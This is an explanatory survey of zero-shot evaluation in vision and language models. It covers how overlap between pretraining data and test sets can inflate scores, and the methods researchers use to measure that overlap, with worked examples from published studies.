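# Fair zero-shot evaluation of pretrained models: when success on an unseen task shows generalisation and when it reflects training-data overlap

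## What does a zero-shot claim assert, and what can make it false?

Zero-shot evaluation tests a machine-learning model on a task, dataset or class of object without giving the model any examples of it, either in extra training or in the prompt. People usually take a good score as evidence of generalisation, meaning that what the model learnt from one body of material carries over to another. Whether they are right depends on what was in the model's training data, which developers of proprietary models often do not disclose.

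Developers build most current models in stages. The first, *pretraining*, uses a large, mostly unlabelled corpus, such as web text for a language model, which learns to predict the next word, or captioned images for some vision models. The result is a *base model*. *Fine-tuning* then trains the model further on a smaller dataset to adapt it to some purpose. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's language model GPT-3, puts the usual size of that dataset at thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples for a single task. *Instruction tuning* is fine-tuning on many tasks at once, each written as an instruction with its answer, so that the model learns to follow requests. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test items with known answers and a scoring rule.

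### Two meanings of "zero-shot"

Zero-shot image recognition dates from about 2008 and usually meant recognising classes of object for which a system had seen no labelled pictures. *A Generalization Theory for Zero-Shot Prediction* (Mehta and Harchaoui, 2025) describes this older setup, in which the training images have labels and every class has a set of descriptive features. A system that had learnt from horses and tigers could recognise a zebra from the features "hooved" and "striped". This approach extends only to new classes, and only when the same features are available at test time. It also assumes that the held-out classes were absent from all earlier training, which early image benchmarks did not always ensure.

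The meaning of "zero-shot" widened in 2021 with OpenAI's image model CLIP, to include unseen datasets as well as unseen classes. CLIP learns which text belongs with which image from a large collection of both. To classify pictures from a new dataset, it turns each class name into a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the phrase that fits the picture best. On ImageNet, a standard photo benchmark, this gave 76.2% accuracy, level with an older network trained on the benchmark's own 1.28 million labelled images. But the word "dog" surely appears in many of CLIP's training captions, so dogs are not an unseen class under the older definition. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) justifies the wider usage by treating an unseen dataset as a proxy for an unseen task, and concedes that the proxy is loose. One of the paper's datasets tests the reading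 of street numbers, a recognisable task. Another, CIFAR-10, is a general-purpose set of small pictures with no obvious real task, and a zero-shot score there mostly measures how well the model copes with pictures from a different source.

In work on language models, "zero-shot" came to describe the prompt. GPT-2 (2019) focused attention on tasks done without fine-tuning, and Brown and colleagues then defined the terms for GPT-3. A few-shot prompt contains several demonstrations of the task, typically 10 to 100, a one-shot prompt contains one, and a zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction. The model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed in all three cases. On the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot and 71.2% few-shot. It had no documents to consult, so it must have picked up most of those facts, in some form, during pretraining, and the zero-shot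 label does not imply that the facts were new to it. In a footnote, Brown and colleagues say that their terms are "intended to remain agnostic" on whether a model learns a new task on the spot or recognises a pattern from its training.

Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, argue that many zero-shot tasks for language models are basically interpolations of the training data, so it is ambiguous what counts as genuinely zero-shot. They have a stake in the comparison, because their own vision model learns from a few hundred hours of video from children's head-mounted cameras, which makes their setting look more demanding. They also point to a third usage of the term, in recent computer vision, where a model trains on a task with labels and is then tested on the same task with a new benchmark.

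Some papers from 2026 use purely operational definitions instead. *Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?* (Di, Wang and Xie, 2026) uses "zero-shot" to mean only that nobody fine-tuned or altered the model for the task and that a text prompt was the sole interface. The paper says explicitly that this does not rule out related supervision during training. *A Theoretical Framework for Understanding and Building "Any-task inference" Capable Foundation Models* (McDermott, Pollet and colleagues, 2026) replaces the term with "any-task inference". A model has this property if there is some procedure for getting a prediction from it for every task in a stated range, however bad the predictions are.

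Some research on graphs (networks of linked items) shows the opposite tendency. *ZeroGAR* (2026) defines zero-shot as requiring that the test graph share no nodes or labels with any training graph. *Billion-Scale Graph Foundation Models* (2026) argues that existing "zero-shot" tests on graph nodes use labelled data from the pretraining graph, which breaks the definition.

An operational claim is hard to get wrong, since anyone with the test script can check it. People conclude from it that the model has generalised beyond its training data. That conclusion can easily be false, and checking it requires some knowledge of the training data.

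### Pretraining data, fine-tuning data and test data

A zero-shot claim about a fine-tuned model depends on how the test data T relates to both the pretraining data P and the fine-tuning data F. Papers on fine-tuning normally describe F and T and show that they differ. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on film reviews and finds that it now answers questions about tax law. If P is a crawl of the web, it contains tax guides, legal forums and quite possibly old exam papers, so T is close to P even though it is far from F. The apparent transfer from film reviews to tax law may then owe little to fine-tuning beyond teaching the model to give an answer. Showing that T differs from F doesn't show that T differs from P, and P is so large and varied that almost any common kind of question is similar to something in it.

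Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) name these gaps in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*. Their taxonomy, GenBench, classifies experiments in natural language processing (NLP) partly by "shift locus", the place in the pipeline where the data changes. A difference between F and T is a *finetune train–test* shift, one between P and F is *pretrain–train*, and one between P and T is *pretrain–test*. *Train–test* covers models with a single relevant training stage, and *multiple loci* covers studies that examine several gaps together. When someone tests a base model zero-shot, there is no F, so the claim depends entirely on the pretrain–test gap.

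Researchers often claim to test generalisation without checking that the test data differs from the training data. Hupkes and colleagues called this *assumed shift* when they applied their taxonomy to 619 experiments in 449 papers. In most of these cases, the assumed difference was between the pretraining data and the test data, and their share had grown over the preceding years. Hupkes and colleagues suggest that this is probably because researchers use very large corpora that are often closed to outsiders. They also put the GPT-3 paper in this category, although Brown and colleagues did search their training data for copies of test items. That search does not contradict the classification, because looking for copies is a narrower job than establishing that two bodies of data differ in kind.

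In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using 128 examples from a dataset called SNLI, and then tested them on seven other datasets for the same task. The largest OPT model they tested, with 30 billion parameters, scored 86.0% on one of these (MNLI) and 49.7% on another (PAWS), where guessing gives 50%. The gap between the fine-tuning data (F) and the test data (T) is explicit, but the gap between the pretraining data (P) and T is not. Boglioni and colleagues tried two methods for detecting test items in P, and the results were inconclusive in most cases, though they saw no sign of outright memorisation. The 86.0% may therefore reflect what the model learned from SNLI or something it had already absorbed from P.

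In their mathematical analysis of models like CLIP, Mehta and Harchaoui attribute part of the zero-shot error to a "prompt bias", which measures how well the prompts fit both the pretraining data and the test data. For example, CLIP's training texts were usually full sentences, and wrapping a bare class name in "A photo of a …" improved its ImageNet accuracy by 1.3%.

### A ladder of overlap

"Close to P" can mean several things. An imaginary arithmetic benchmark might contain this multiple-choice item: *Three pencils cost 45p. How much do twelve pencils cost? (A) £1.35 (B) £1.80 (C) £5.40 (D) 60p.* The answer is B, and the training data might help a model find it in the following ways.

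| Kind of overlap | What the training data contains |
|---|---|
| Exact duplicate | A web page that reprints the item and marks B as correct |
| Semantic duplicate | A French translation with the answer, or a forum post working out that a dozen pencils at three for 45p come to £1.80 |
| Domain overlap | A workbook of other problems about prices and quantities |
| Task familiarity | A quiz on capital cities with four lettered options and an answer key |
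| None of these | Novels and weather reports |

*Contamination* means that test items, or duplicates of them, are present in the training data, so it covers the top two rows. Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024), in *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, define it a little more narrowly, as any leak that gives a signal for the correct answer to at least one test item. A question that appears without its answer generally does not count, though they expect it to help. They do count paraphrases, reformatted items and answers that appear without their questions. They call practice with the task from other sources "prior task understanding", which they say is not contamination but may still violate the assumption behind "zero-shot".

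Semantic duplicates and domain overlap differ by degree. If the pencils were changed to erasers, most people would still call the item a duplicate, but if the numbers were changed as well, it would be just another price problem. There is no agreed cutoff between the two, so any count of duplicates depends on the cutoff chosen.

The ladder ranks types of overlap by how directly the material reveals the answer, but their effects on scores need not follow that order. Palavalli and colleagues continued pretraining GPT-2 Large, a small model by present standards, either on test items or on an equal number of other items from the same dataset. The other items often helped about as much as the test items. The researchers then fine-tuned all of these models on the task before testing them, so the experiment does not measure zero-shot scores. Still, the results make it unsafe to assume that training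 data did not raise an uncontaminated model's score.

Di and colleagues use a similar analysis of overlap to choose their tests. They asked image generators to mark out a named object in manga drawings. The generators' training data may well include manga, but hardly any with objects already marked out. One generator, Nano Banana 2, scored 55.4 on a 100-point measure of how well the marked region matches the true one, against 18.0 for the best specialist system. This is better evidence of generalisation than a score on ordinary photographs would be, but it still depends on a plausible guess about what the undisclosed training data contains.

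### How much overlap adds to a score

Suppose that training covers a share $q$ of the test items, in the sense that the model has met them or their duplicates. The model answers the covered items correctly at a rate $a$ and the remaining items at a rate $b$. Its score is

$$s = qa + (1-q)b.$$

Two hypothetical models, X and Y, both get 95% of the test items covered by their training data right and 60% of the rest. Training data covers 5% of the test for X and 40% for Y.

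- Model X: 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.6175, or about 62%.
- Model Y: 0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.74, or 74%.

Y leads X by twelve points on a leaderboard, although the two models score the same on questions that were in neither model's training data. If X were somewhat better than Y on new questions, scoring 65%, its leaderboard score would still be only 66.5%, and Y would stay ahead.

Rearranging the formula gives $s = b + q(a-b)$, so the inflation is $q(a-b)$. The inflation therefore depends on how hard the test is as well as on how much of it leaked. If both models could already answer 93% of new items, the same difference in coverage would separate them by less than one point. On a very hard test, where a model solves 5% of new items, 40% coverage would lift the score to 41%, and 36 of those 41 points would be inflation.

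A single published score can't determine the formula's three unknowns. An uncontaminated model would also score 74% if it answered 74% of new items correctly. The formula also treats covered and uncovered items as equally hard. Items that appear all over the web may be easier, in which case the model would have got more than a share $b$ of them right without having seen them, and $a-b$ overstates the effect of exposure.

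### Three claims that one score may have to support

Suppose model Y reached its 74% after fine-tuning with method M. People might cite the number as evidence that Y can now answer questions like these, that Y has a general ability to reason about proportions, or that M caused the improvement. The same training-data overlap can undermine one of these claims without affecting another.

The claim about what Y can do now is the most robust. Domain overlap and task familiarity don't undermine it, because a school that wants help with price problems doesn't need Y to be new to them or to multiple choice. Duplicates do undermine it, because the school will ask its own questions and should expect accuracy nearer 60% than 74%. But if the training data covers users' questions as often as it covered the test items, as might happen with common factual queries, 74% is the right forecast.

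For the claim of general ability, even $b$ may overstate what the model can do. An item with no duplicates in the training data can still closely resemble thousands of examples there, so domain overlap matters as well. The results of Boglioni and colleagues give reason for caution, since the same fine-tuned model looked competent on MNLI and no better than guessing on PAWS. Task familiarity can mislead in either direction, because practice with the format raises a score without any gain in reasoning, and an unfamiliar format can hide an ability the model has. Brown and colleagues call the zero-shot setting "unfairly hard" in some cases, because even a person may not be able to tell from an instruction alone what form the answer should take.

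The claim about M, that training on one thing caused better performance on another, is a *transfer claim*. Testing it requires a comparison with the same base model without M. Both versions share any contamination in P, but its effect cancels out only if M leaves $a$ unchanged. Suppose that before M the model reproduced the right answer for only 70% of covered items. Its score was 0.40 × 0.70 + 0.60 × 0.60 = 64%. If M raises that rate to 95% and does nothing for new items, the score rises to 74%. M really did cause this ten-point gain, but none of it is new skill at arithmetic. Task familiarity in F can produce a similar gain by teaching the model to reply with a single letter, which would raise both $a$ and $b$. If the comparison is with a different model, whose developer may have included practice on the test task, there is no reason to expect anything to cancel.

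## Were the "unseen" classes and tasks of zero-shot benchmarks really unseen?

Researchers once tried to ensure that test material was new to a model by keeping some classes of object, or some kinds of task, out of training and testing only on those. This held-out design was standard in zero-shot image and video recognition until about 2021, when two research groups applied it to language models. It has since fallen out of use in both areas, because current models learn from web text and captions that nobody has sorted into classes or tasks. The older image and video systems learnt from labelled classes, so people could count the overlap between training and test classes, and it was often large. Researchers had kept the test material out of the training they ran themselves but paid less attention to the data already used to pretrain their models.

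### Image classes that ImageNet already contained

In a typical zero-shot image system of the mid-2010s, a neural network turned each picture into a list of numbers, called features, and a smaller model learnt to match those features to descriptions of the classes. Researchers held out the test classes when they trained the smaller model, but the feature network was usually pretrained to tell apart the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K, which included some of the test classes.

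Xian, Schiele and Akata (2017), in *Zero-Shot Learning*, checked four standard datasets against the ImageNet labels. In Animals with Attributes (AWA), six of the ten "unseen" animals were ImageNet classes, including the chimpanzee, the giant panda and the hippopotamus. Every method they tried was more accurate on the overlapping classes than on the others. They argued that training the feature network is part of training the model, so it should not involve test classes either. They then drew up new splits, in which no test class appears in ImageNet-1K, and ran ten methods on the old and new versions. Averaging their results over the ten methods gives this:

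| Dataset | Old test classes found in ImageNet-1K | Mean accuracy, old split | Mean accuracy, new split |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWA (animals) | 6 of 10 | 69.8% | 53.6% |
| aPY (objects and animals) | 7 of 12 | 32.6% | 33.3% |
| SUN (scenes) | 6 of 72 | 52.7% | 50.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 1 of 50 | 47.6% | 47.2% |

Three of the four rows fit the formula for inflation, $q(a-b)$. On AWA the covered share $q$ is 0.6 and the mean fall is 16.2 points, which implies that exposure raised accuracy on covered classes by about 27 points. With the same advantage, the formula predicts a fall of about two points on SUN and half a point on CUB, close to the observed falls. It also predicts a fall of about 16 points on aPY, but eight of the ten methods did better on the new split.

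Besides changing the overlap, a new split tests different classes, which may be easier or harder, and on aPY it also cut the number of training images from 12,695 to 5,932. So neither the fall on AWA nor the rise on aPY isolates the effect of exposure. Pandas and hippos, for example, may just be easy to recognise. Still, all ten methods lost between 9 and 20 points on AWA, and exposure probably contributed to that. The choice of split also affected which method looked best. On aPY, a method called SYNC went from first place to last.

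Xian and colleagues accidentally found a better-controlled comparison. SYNC had a published score of 62.8% on the SUN scenes, and its developers confirmed that the features came from a network pretrained on Places, a scene dataset that shares classes with SUN. With ImageNet features, the score was 59.1%. The test was the same, so the difficulty of the classes can't explain the gap. But domain overlap could explain it, since a network trained on scenes should be good at scenes even if no class is shared.

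Researchers could not always rerun a test with a different network. For example, the AWA images had no public licence, so people could download only precomputed features. Xian, Lampert and colleagues (2017) released a replacement dataset that included the images in a longer version of *Zero-Shot Learning*.

The old tests also made the task easier by offering only unseen classes as possible answers. When Xian and colleagues added the training classes to the options, the accuracy of one of the best methods on AWA's unseen animals fell from 59.9% to 16.8%. Hascoet, Ariki and Takiguchi (2019) argued in *On zero-shot recognition of generic objects* that structural faults in the larger ImageNet zero-shot benchmark had instead made existing methods look less accurate than they were, although they also found that the benchmark allowed a trivial solution.

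### Actions in video

Zero-shot video recognition had the same problem. Its features came from networks pretrained on labelled clips, usually from the Kinetics or Sports-1M datasets, and the standard tests were UCF101, with 101 human actions, and HMDB51, with 51.

Brattoli, Perona and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Zero-shot Video Classification*, proposed that test classes should overlap with neither the training classes nor the pretraining classes. Comparing names alone would miss some overlaps, because "jump rope" and "skipping rope" are the same action. They therefore converted each class name into a vector with Word2Vec, which places words with similar uses close together, and dropped any training class within a small distance of a test class. Of the 700 Kinetics classes, 664 remained after the comparison with UCF101 and HMDB51, and 605 when they added a third test set, ActivityNet.

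The paper's best model scored 48.0% on UCF101 after training on the 664 classes and 44.1% after training on the 605. None of the 59 extra classes removed was close enough to a UCF101 class to break the rule, but the score still fell 3.9 points without them. Some of the drop may reflect the general benefit of more varied training, which the paper also demonstrates, and some may come from losing classes that fall just outside the cutoff but are still useful.

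According to Brattoli and colleagues, all earlier methods had some overlap between training and test classes. One method had 23 overlapping classes but did not consistently outperform their model. It scored lower on UCF101, at 42.5%, and higher on HMDB51, at 51.8% against 32.7%. Their own baseline also had overlap, because it used a fixed network pretrained on the original 400 Kinetics classes. It still scored only 26.8% on UCF101, against 43.0% for the same design trained from scratch on the filtered classes.

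Huang, Delany and Mckeever (2021), in *Fairer Evaluation of Zero Shot Action Recognition in Videos*, found that those 400 classes overlap with 61 of the 101 actions in UCF101 and 28 of the 51 in HMDB51. Sports-1M overlaps with 36 actions in UCF101 and 17 in HMDB51. The paper lists 13 publications that took features from networks pretrained on Sports-1M or the 400-class dataset, and marks those whose test classes overlapped with the pretraining classes.

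They also addressed the objection that overlapping classes might be easier. For each method, they took the difference in accuracy between overlapping and truly unseen classes and divided it by the average of the two accuracies. They then subtracted the same quantity computed for hand-crafted features, which involve no pretraining. If overlapping classes are easier for every method, the subtraction removes that effect.

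On UCF101, the remaining advantage was mostly between 10% and 52%. These figures are relative, so for a method with an average accuracy of 20%, an advantage of 50% means a gap of ten percentage points. On HMDB51, the advantage was 6% to 10% with Sports-1M features, and most methods showed no advantage with Kinetics features. Huang and colleagues suggest that HMDB51's cluttered clips have too little in common with Kinetics clips of the same action. If so, a shared label is only a rough sign of shared content, and a count of overlapping labels can overstate or understate the problem.

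In a second experiment, one method's accuracy rose from 20.5% to 22.8% when the share of overlapping classes in the UCF101 test was raised from about 35% to 50%. With hand-crafted features, its accuracy stayed at about 16.5%.

Two papers proposed ways to correct for this overlap. *A New Split for Evaluating True Zero-Shot Action Recognition* (2021) introduced a split called TruZe, which, as *Telling Stories for Common Sense Zero-Shot Action Recognition* (2023) explains, accounts for the Kinetics classes among the supposedly unseen ones. Even when methods were given a few examples of each class, their accuracy was up to 6.2% lower on the new UCF101 split and up to 17.1% lower on HMDB51. *End-to-End Semantic Video Transformer for Zero-Shot Action Recognition* (2022) recommends deleting overlapping classes from the test, which is far easier than deleting them from the training data. This leaves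 a small test of 30 classes drawn from three datasets.

Both fixes depend on knowing the pretraining labels. *Is Temporal Prompting All We Need For Limited Labeled Action Recognition?* (2025) reports 79.6% for a CLIP-based model on the TruZe version of UCF101, compared with 45.5% for the best older method it lists. TruZe excludes Kinetics classes from the test, but CLIP learnt from web captions, which have no list of classes to check and probably mention many of the test actions.

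### Whole tasks held out from language models

Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, applied the held-out design to types of task. They instruction-tuned a Google base model with 137 billion parameters to produce FLAN. First they sorted 62 public datasets into twelve clusters, such as translation, sentiment analysis and natural language inference (NLI, judging whether one sentence follows from another). For each dataset they wrote ten templates that turn its items into instructions.

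"Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners" trained a separate FLAN model for each task cluster it tested. For natural language inference (NLI), it trained the base model on other clusters, with no NLI datasets, and then tested the result zero-shot on NLI. For translation, it started again from the base model, this time including NLI and holding out translation. It also removed clusters that seemed too similar to the one being tested. The NLI model, for example, was trained without paraphrase datasets, because deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing is close to deciding whether one follows from the other.

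FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. That count uses the template that did best on labelled development examples, so it relies on a little information about the supposedly unseen task. FLAN also outperformed its own base model on most datasets, but on only three of the seven commonsense and pronoun tasks that amount to finishing a sentence or paragraph.

Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, divided their datasets into twelve types of task and held out four types completely: NLI, sentence completion, working out what a pronoun refers to, and telling apart the senses of a word. They trained a single model, T0, with 11 billion parameters, on the remaining types and tested it on all four. T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets, although GPT-3 is about 16 times larger. They reported the median score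 over all their prompts, because picking the best prompt with labelled examples would leak information about the test.

The two teams drew task boundaries differently. T0's training included paraphrase datasets, so under Wei and colleagues' rule, NLI was not an unseen task for T0. Both teams acknowledge that the grouping is partly a matter of judgement. Sanh and colleagues grouped datasets mainly by format, so a held-out task type can still require the same knowledge as one in the training set.

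### What holding out a task controls

The hold-out keeps the test data T apart from the fine-tuning data F, but not from the pretraining data P. Since FLAN and its base model share P, FLAN's improvement over the base model is still good evidence that fine-tuning on other tasks helped.

On TriviaQA, the base model scored 18.4% without examples, and FLAN scored 55.0% after tuning that included no trivia datasets. But the base model also reached 55.1% when its prompt contained ten examples, so it must have learned most of the answers before tuning. Sanh and colleagues point out that many websites consist of trivia questions with their answers, the same material someone would use to train a model for this task. They suspect that examples like these in the pretraining data play a large part in zero-shot generalisation.

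Differences in P may also explain why the two studies disagree about small models. Wei and colleagues found that instruction tuning made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at held-out tasks, whereas Sanh and colleagues found that it helped a model with 3 billion. Sanh and colleagues attribute the difference partly to how their base model was pretrained and partly to their more varied prompts.

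Both groups searched P for leaked test data as a separate safeguard. Wei and colleagues flagged every test item that shared a run of about 13 words with the pretraining text and rescored FLAN on the rest. They found no general tendency for FLAN to score lower on these clean items, but some datasets had very few of them. One NLI dataset had only 14 out of 1,000, mostly because its background passages come from Wikipedia. Like Brown and colleagues with GPT-3, they searched only for copied text, not for other examples of the same task.

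### Datasets released after the training data

If pretraining data contains training examples for well-known tasks, a model should do better on datasets that were already public when its developers collected that data. Li and Flanigan (2023), in *Task Contamination*, tested this prediction on GPT-3 models and several open ones. The models did better on datasets released before the collection date than on those released after it. On classification tasks where contamination was impossible, they rarely showed a statistically significant improvement over always giving the most common answer, with or without examples in the prompt.

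Newer datasets may be harder, because people often build a new benchmark when models already do well on the old ones, and that alone would produce the same pattern. Li and Flanigan control for difficulty, which weakens this explanation but doesn't rule it out. A full control would need to measure how hard a dataset is for an equally capable model that had never trained on the task, and nobody has such a model. The comparison with the most common answer doesn't rule it out either, because a model can score near that baseline on a task that is familiar but hard. One could instead compare models with earlier and later collection dates on the same dataset, but later models tend to be better anyway.

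Li and Flanigan also inspected training data, got models to reproduce examples of the tasks, and ran a membership inference attack, a statistical test of whether a model trained on a given text. These methods produced further evidence of contamination, so the case is stronger than it would be from dates alone. It seems safe to conclude that exposure explains part of the gap between old and new datasets, but the size of that part is uncertain. The poor results on uncontaminated tasks come from models available by 2023 and are weak evidence about current ones.

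### Similar examples under different task names

Comparing release dates still classifies each task as either in the training data or not. He, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *The Right Time Matters*, argue that the task is the wrong unit for this classification. They instruction-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, an open base model from Meta, and tested it repeatedly on tasks absent from the fine-tuning data. Within ten training steps, covering just 160 examples, its scores for agreement with the reference answers rose from about 15 to over 35.

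They then trained on the same examples in different orders and measured test loss, which is lower when the model gives the correct answer a higher probability. The loss on unseen tasks followed much the same course whether the examples came in random order or one from each task in turn. When the examples came in blocks, one task after another, the loss on some unseen tasks dropped suddenly partway through training. For three of these tasks, the drops came at steps 150, 400 and 450. A small part of the training data apparently accounted for much of the improvement on each of them.

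He and colleagues measured how similar each training example was to the test set, using embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a vector. They compared training that started with the most similar examples, training that started with the least similar ones, and training in random order. Training on highly similar examples early greatly improved performance on the unseen tasks. Arranging examples individually also worked better than keeping each task's examples together. He and colleagues conclude that the generalisation is not truly "zero-shot" and depends on similarity between individual training and test examples.

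For example, an NLI item about a man buying bread may have more in common with a paraphrase item about shopping than with an NLI item about a contract. Removing every dataset labelled "NLI" would leave the paraphrase item in the training data.

Because the researchers chose the order, the effect of order is causal. The broader conclusion is less certain because it comes from one fairly small model and mostly from loss, which can improve without the model getting more answers right. Similar examples may also help by showing the expected form of an answer. The fast early gains suggest this, since 160 examples can't teach much content. LLaMA-2's pretraining data may also have already contained all of these tasks. Even so, the results are a good reason to doubt that a task with a new name contains new material.

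### What an "unseen" test suite guarantees

Holding out tasks became even harder when developers began mixing instruction data into pretraining, often in a late stage called *midtraining*, which uses a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset. A base model may now have been trained to follow instructions before any declared fine-tuning, so comparing it with its fine-tuned version no longer isolates the effect of instruction training.

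Some open projects have responded by dividing their tests into development tests and held-out tests. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an openly documented method for turning a base model into an assistant, used one suite to choose data and settings and kept another, the unseen suite, for the final evaluation. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes a similar division for a family of models with public training data. The team did not run OLMo 2 on the held-out tests before release, but could not guarantee the same for the models it compared with OLMo 2. Gains on the development tests largely carried over to the held-out ones. The paper calls for all developers to keep some tests unseen and declare which ones. The successor project, Olmo 3, also separates the two kinds of test.

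"Unseen" here means that the developers did not choose a data mixture or a training setting because it raised the scores on those tests. This precaution is useful because a team that makes hundreds of choices and always keeps the best-scoring variant will gradually fit its model to the quirks of its tests, even if no test item leaks. The protection is weaker for the next version, since its developers will know the published scores.

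The unseen suite in Tülu 3 would still count as unseen even if the pretraining data included a web page with all the test answers. Outsiders cannot rule this out, because Tülu 3 starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models, whose pretraining data is not public.

Olmo 3's developers also searched for copies, using software that *Olmo 3* (2025) describes. It removes midtraining documents that contain the same word sequences as any benchmark in the project's evaluation suite. The first version failed on two reading-comprehension datasets because of processing errors. The team concentrated on midtraining and gave the much larger main corpus less attention, because earlier research suggests that models memorise most strongly near the end of training. Matching word sequences also misses most paraphrases and translations. The data is public, so other people can look for those, and *Soft Contamination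 Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) did so in a 1% sample of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all of its instruction-tuning data.

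## How is similarity to training data measured, and do scores follow it?

A search for copied text, like the one the Olmo 3 team ran, finds only the test items that the training data repeats almost word for word. Researchers use other measures to detect paraphrases, material on the same subject and the vocabulary a test relies on. These measures often give different results for the same data, and a high value on one does not always accompany a high test score.

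### Matching runs of words

An *n-gram* is a run of *n* consecutive words. An n-gram search looks up every n-gram from a test item in an index of the training data and flags the item if enough of them appear there. Brown and colleagues used runs of 8 to 13 words for GPT-3, depending on how long a dataset's items were. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* that developers choose different lengths, thresholds and rules about small mismatches, so their published overlap rates are hard to compare.

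The arithmetic question "Three pencils cost 45p. How much do twelve pencils cost?" has ten words. It contains three runs of eight words and none of thirteen, so a search for matching 13-word runs can't flag the question on its own, even if a web page reprints it exactly. Changing "pencils" to "erasers" breaks all three eight-word runs, so an 8-word search misses the near copy.

False alarms are common too. Zhang and colleagues compared several test sets with the Pile, a large open text corpus, and found leaked questions but also news quotations, stock phrases and the full name of a Nikon lens. One match was a 14-word phrase ending in "could be a complete and accurate list of the", which opens multiple questions in a law-school admission test. This match suggests that the corpus contains questions of this type, which could make a model familiar with the task, but it doesn't reveal any answers.

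The result also depends on how much of the corpus researchers search. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (Kim, Chung and colleagues, 2026) looked for 13-word matches in a sample of up to a million documents from DCLM, a filtered web corpus. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a compressed index for searching such a corpus in full, and labels a test item "dirty" if enough of its text appears there.

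| Benchmark | Items with a match in the DCLM sample (Kim and colleagues) | Dirty items in DCLM-baseline (*Infini-gram mini*) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.64% | 27.7% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.08% | 32.6% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 0.02% | 32.3% |

The two searches use different matching rules, but most of the gap probably comes from the sample size. A test item that appears on a handful of pages among billions is unlikely to turn up in a sample of a million, so a low rate from a sample is weak evidence that a corpus is free of test items.

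### Searching by meaning

Comparing embeddings can reveal paraphrases and translations that share few words with the test item. Software lists the pairs of test items and training documents whose embedding vectors point in nearly the same direction, and a person or a language model then checks which pairs are real duplicates. The search for paraphrases in Olmo 3's data used this method.

The judging step is necessary because an embedding mostly reflects what a text is about. Changing "twelve pencils" to "fifteen pencils" would hardly move the vector, but it would change the answer.

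An audit of an image model shows how much the overlap count depends on how matches are judged. Woo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Forest and Trees in Images & Long Captions*, trained a CLIP-like model on about 27 million web images and tested it on 25,417 others. A copy-detection model compared the two sets and found 1,195 candidate pairs above a similarity threshold. The researchers inspected these pairs and confirmed only 15 test images as overlaps, or 0.06% of the test set. Removing these images and their captions changed the average scores of their model and two competitors by at most 0.02 points.

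The small effect was predictable. Inflation over all test images is $q(a-b)$, and since $a-b$ can't exceed 1, inflation can't exceed $q$, which here is 0.06 percentage points. The audit is good evidence that copied images did not produce the model's scores. But nobody inspected the pairs below the threshold, and a copy detector is not designed to detect domain overlap, such as thousands of other photographs of city streets.

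Some studies skip the judging and use similarity itself as the measure. For a test item $t$ and pretraining data $P$, the nearest-neighbour similarity is

$$s(t) = \max_{x \in P} \operatorname{sim}(t, x),$$

where $\operatorname{sim}$ is usually cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two vectors point the same way. Yauney, Reif and Mimno (2023), in *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance*, computed this against every document in two large corpora. The maximum is the same whether a corpus holds one close document or a thousand, so they also averaged the similarity over the 1,000 closest. Neither number shows whether the close documents contain the answer. If the software stores a single vector for a long document, a copied question in the middle of it may not register at all.

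### Counting concepts and words

Another approach is to count how often the concepts in a test occur in the training data. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, collected 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets, mostly class names and nouns from captions. They searched the training captions for each concept, used an image-tagging model to search the training images, and counted the image–caption pairs where both searches found it. Checking both matters because in 5% to 36% of pairs, depending on the dataset, the image and its caption had no concept in common.

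A count of this kind doesn't distinguish a photograph of a violin from a sketch of one. It also doesn't record what else was in the picture. For that, researchers use pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

$$\operatorname{pmi}(c_1, c_2) = \log \frac{p(c_1, c_2)}{p(c_1)\,p(c_2)}.$$

Suppose "broom" is in one caption in 1,000 and "spaniel" is in one in 10,000. By chance, one caption in 10 million would contain both. If one in a million does, the ratio is 10 and the PMI is log 10. A PMI of zero means the words occur together as often as expected by chance, and a negative PMI means they occur together less often.

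For text, Kim and colleagues compare the whole vocabulary of a benchmark with that of a training corpus. Write $T(w)$ for the share of the benchmark's words that are the word $w$, and $P(w)$ for its share of the training words. Their measure, *unigram cross-entropy*, is

$$\mathrm{UCE} = -\sum_w T(w) \log_2 P(w).$$

A word that makes up one in 1,000 training words counts for about 10 bits, and a word that makes up one in a million counts for about 20. The total is low when the benchmark's words are common in the training data. Word order doesn't affect the total, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" get the same score.

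### Testing a model whose data is closed

Outsiders can't run any of these searches on a closed corpus, so they look for traces in the model's behaviour. Zhang and colleagues describe several such tests. Golchin and Surdeanu (2023) give the model a dataset's name and the start of an item and check whether it continues with the original text. Shi and colleagues (2023) look at the words in a passage to which the model assigns the lowest probability, because a text it has trained on should contain few very improbable words.

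Oren and colleagues (2023) check whether a model has been exposed to a test by using the order of the test's items, which is usually arbitrary. A model without exposure has a one in 100 chance of giving the published order a higher probability than each of 99 random shuffles. This method would not detect exposure if the developer had shuffled the items before training.

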